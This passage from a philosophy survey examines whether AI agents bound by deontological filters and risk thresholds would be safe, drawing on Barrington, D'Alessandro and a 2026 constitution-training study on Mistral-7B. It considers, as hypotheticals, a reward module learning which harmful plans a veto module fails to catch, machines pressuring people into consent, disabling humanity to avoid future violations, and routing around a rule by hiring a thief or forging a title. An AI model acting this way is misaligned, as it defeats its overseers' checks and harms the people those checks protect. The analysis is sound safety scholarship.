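To deal with risk, Barrington modifies lexical priority. The agent calculates the expected seriousness of its violations, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number, and uses benefits to choose between acts with the same rounded value. Suppose the grain machine rounds to the nearest 0.1. A 3% risk of taking one unit comes to 0.03, which rounds to 0, so it may send the torn sack. A 3% risk of taking all six of Ana's units comes to 0.18, which rounds to 0.2, so it must leave them alone. A threshold on probability would treat these two risks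 alike. Rounding also stops a one-in-a-billion difference in risk from settling most choices, as it would under strict lexical priority.

Sending two doubtful sacks is still a problem, because each risk rounds to 0 but together they come to about 0.06, which rounds to 0.1. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. We would then need to decide which earlier risks count, and whether to include risks taken by other machines.

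Barrington accepts that such an agent doesn't maximize expected value. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. Otherwise, pulling it will only frighten her. If a 1% risk rounds to 0 and enough lives are at stake, Ronnie ought to pull the trigger. Yet he ought not to pull it if he knows that the next chamber is loaded, or if he knows that it is empty. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if an agent ought to do the same thing in either case, it ought to do that thing when it doesn't know which case it is in. Barrington explains that Ronnie has something to gain and no constraint to stop him only when he is uncertain.

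The explanation is coherent, but it gives an agent a reason to stay uncertain. Sending the torn sack unchecked is worth 10 and checking first is worth only 9.7, as with the score based on the register. Barrington thinks violations should also count as bad outcomes when the agent compares benefits, which partly solves the problem. If taking Ana's sack has a disvalue above 10, checking first is the better choice.

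One objection is that an agent like this is irrational, since it will sometimes choose a course that is certain to turn out worse than another. Barrington replies that the agent doesn't judge acts by their outcomes alone, so by its own standards it hasn't made a mistake. A second objection is that training will gradually remove the constraints because violating them brings more reward. He answers that this depends on what the training rewards. Designers could punish a medical system for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the drug cures the headache. Or they could train one module to maximize reward and a second to veto its riskier proposals. The first module would then learn that vetoed plans bring no reward.

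But it would also learn which bad plans the second module fails to recognize. Barrington mentions a system that is forbidden to kill people and instead makes them so miserable that they kill themselves. A veto on taking grain without consent has the same weakness if the machine can wear Ana down until she agrees.

### Would a system with duties be safe?

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, doubts that a system would be safe even if it perfectly obeyed a deontological theory, one based on duties and prohibitions. Many such theories hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Having a child causes the child both pains and pleasures, so unless the pleasures are dramatically greater, having children seems to be wrong. A related argument concludes that one should do as little as possible, because almost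 any act affects who will be born and therefore causes some future harm. D'Alessandro thinks this second argument has a good answer, but he worries that a machine, unlike a person, might not treat an alarming conclusion as a reason to doubt its principles.

A machine that thinks procreation is wrong need not stop people from having children, since its duties concern its own acts. But if it aims to minimize its own future violations, and expects people to use it to create 10²³ new beings, then disabling ten billion people now might seem better than helping to create those beings later. This reasoning has the same structure as the faulty update. A filter on each present act prevents the machine from following it, provided that disabling people is on the list of forbidden acts.

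The filter doesn't block harmful plans made up of permitted steps. D'Alessandro suggests that the machine might persuade a few powerful leaders, or legitimately acquire much of what civilization needs and refuse to sell it at affordable prices. This problem is especially troubling for entitlement, because a grain machine that takes nothing without consent could still buy all the grain in the village and let people starve. D'Alessandro thinks theories like Nozick's may escape the argument about procreation, because creating a child need not involve using her without her consent. But they have well-known difficulties with people who buy up a scarce vital resource or sell medicine at prices patients can't pay. Many libertarians would limit property rights in such cases, though D'Alessandro finds it unclear which of their principles would prevent a catastrophe.

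D'Alessandro thinks adding absolute safety rules is not a simple fix, because a threshold on risk doesn't rank the options that exceed it. If every option is forbidden, a machine should still choose a thousand deaths over human extinction. Barrington's rounding does rank these options, but it doesn't resolve D'Alessandro's other worry, that the original theory may require exactly what the safety rules forbid.

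### Do trained constraints carry over to new cases?

These arguments mostly assume that designers can give a system the constraints they want. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how far training in one area spreads to others. They took copies of Mistral-7B, a small language model they had already trained only to be helpful, and trained each copy on answers revised to fit one of four written constitutions. Three were deontological, consequentialist and virtue-based, and the fourth required the model to be subordinate to humans. Each copy was trained on 500 helpful answers and 500 about safety. For some copies, the safety answers were all about harassment or all about illegal acts.

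The original model gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. Even the worst narrowly trained copy reduced this by about 56 percentage points across a broad safety test. The deontological copies also tended to agree with statements about a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences, although nobody had trained them on such statements.

So a general outlook can spread from a few kinds of training case to others, but it is much less clear that a limit can. All four constitutions recommend refusing most of the requests in the safety test, and the other test covers only what the model would say. Neither test includes cases where the model would gain a large benefit by breaking its rule, which is where a side constraint and a penalty differ. The deontological constitution also had no consistent advantage in safety. Among the copies trained only on harassment, the consequentialist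 one was the safest overall.

### A ranking in another form?

When the outcome of each act is known, a filter can be rewritten as a ranking. If benefits lie between 0 and B, each permitted act scores its benefit, and each forbidden act scores its benefit minus (B + 1). Every forbidden act then scores below every permitted one, so the machine chooses the same act as it would under the filter whenever something is permitted.

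Limits on risk can also be rewritten as a utility, because a history can include how large a risk the agent knowingly ran. A utility that subtracts B + 1 whenever the machine runs more than a 5% risk of theft gives the same verdicts as the threshold. The lottery and Ronnie's choice conflict with expected utility only if the utility depends solely on what happens to the grain or to Amber. As before, the translation is uninformative because it is so easy to find.

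Makarova and Abbas describe a similar circularity. In their logic, an obligation is whatever holds when an agent acts optimally under some utility. Their constrained problem therefore amounts to maximizing the mission's reward among the policies that are best under a second, moral reward, which they never write down. Writing it down might require a utility over whole histories, and the natural criterion for which histories score highest is the norm itself.

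The choice of format still matters to a builder, because a wrong number affects the two formats differently. In Cara's case, a penalty of 100 for disconnecting her was too small once future deliveries were worth thousands. A filter that forbids disconnecting her applies however much the deliveries are worth. But it offers no extra protection where the machine can get around the definition of a violation. For example, the machine could hire a thief if the filter covers only its own takings, or forge a title if the filter only checks the register.

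### What the filter leaves owing

A filter represents Ana's refusal better than a penalty does. Her refusal removes an option and her consent restores it, so nobody has to assign a value to her grain. However, a filter could protect the village oak just as firmly, so it doesn't explain what it means to owe someone something any better than a lower score did.

The filter can also handle some debts without the daily penalty that a utility needed. If Ben justifiably takes a unit from Ana to save a life, the filter can forbid him to use his next spare unit for anything except repaying her. But if he has nothing to repay her with, a rule that demands immediate repayment leaves him with no permitted act.

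Taking a risk can also create a debt, which is easier to miss. Suppose the machine sends the torn sack, as a 5% threshold allows, and the sack turns out to be Ana's. The grain is still hers, and she never agreed to give it up. To get it back to her, the builder has to record debts by whose grain the machine actually took, even when the filter permitted the risk.
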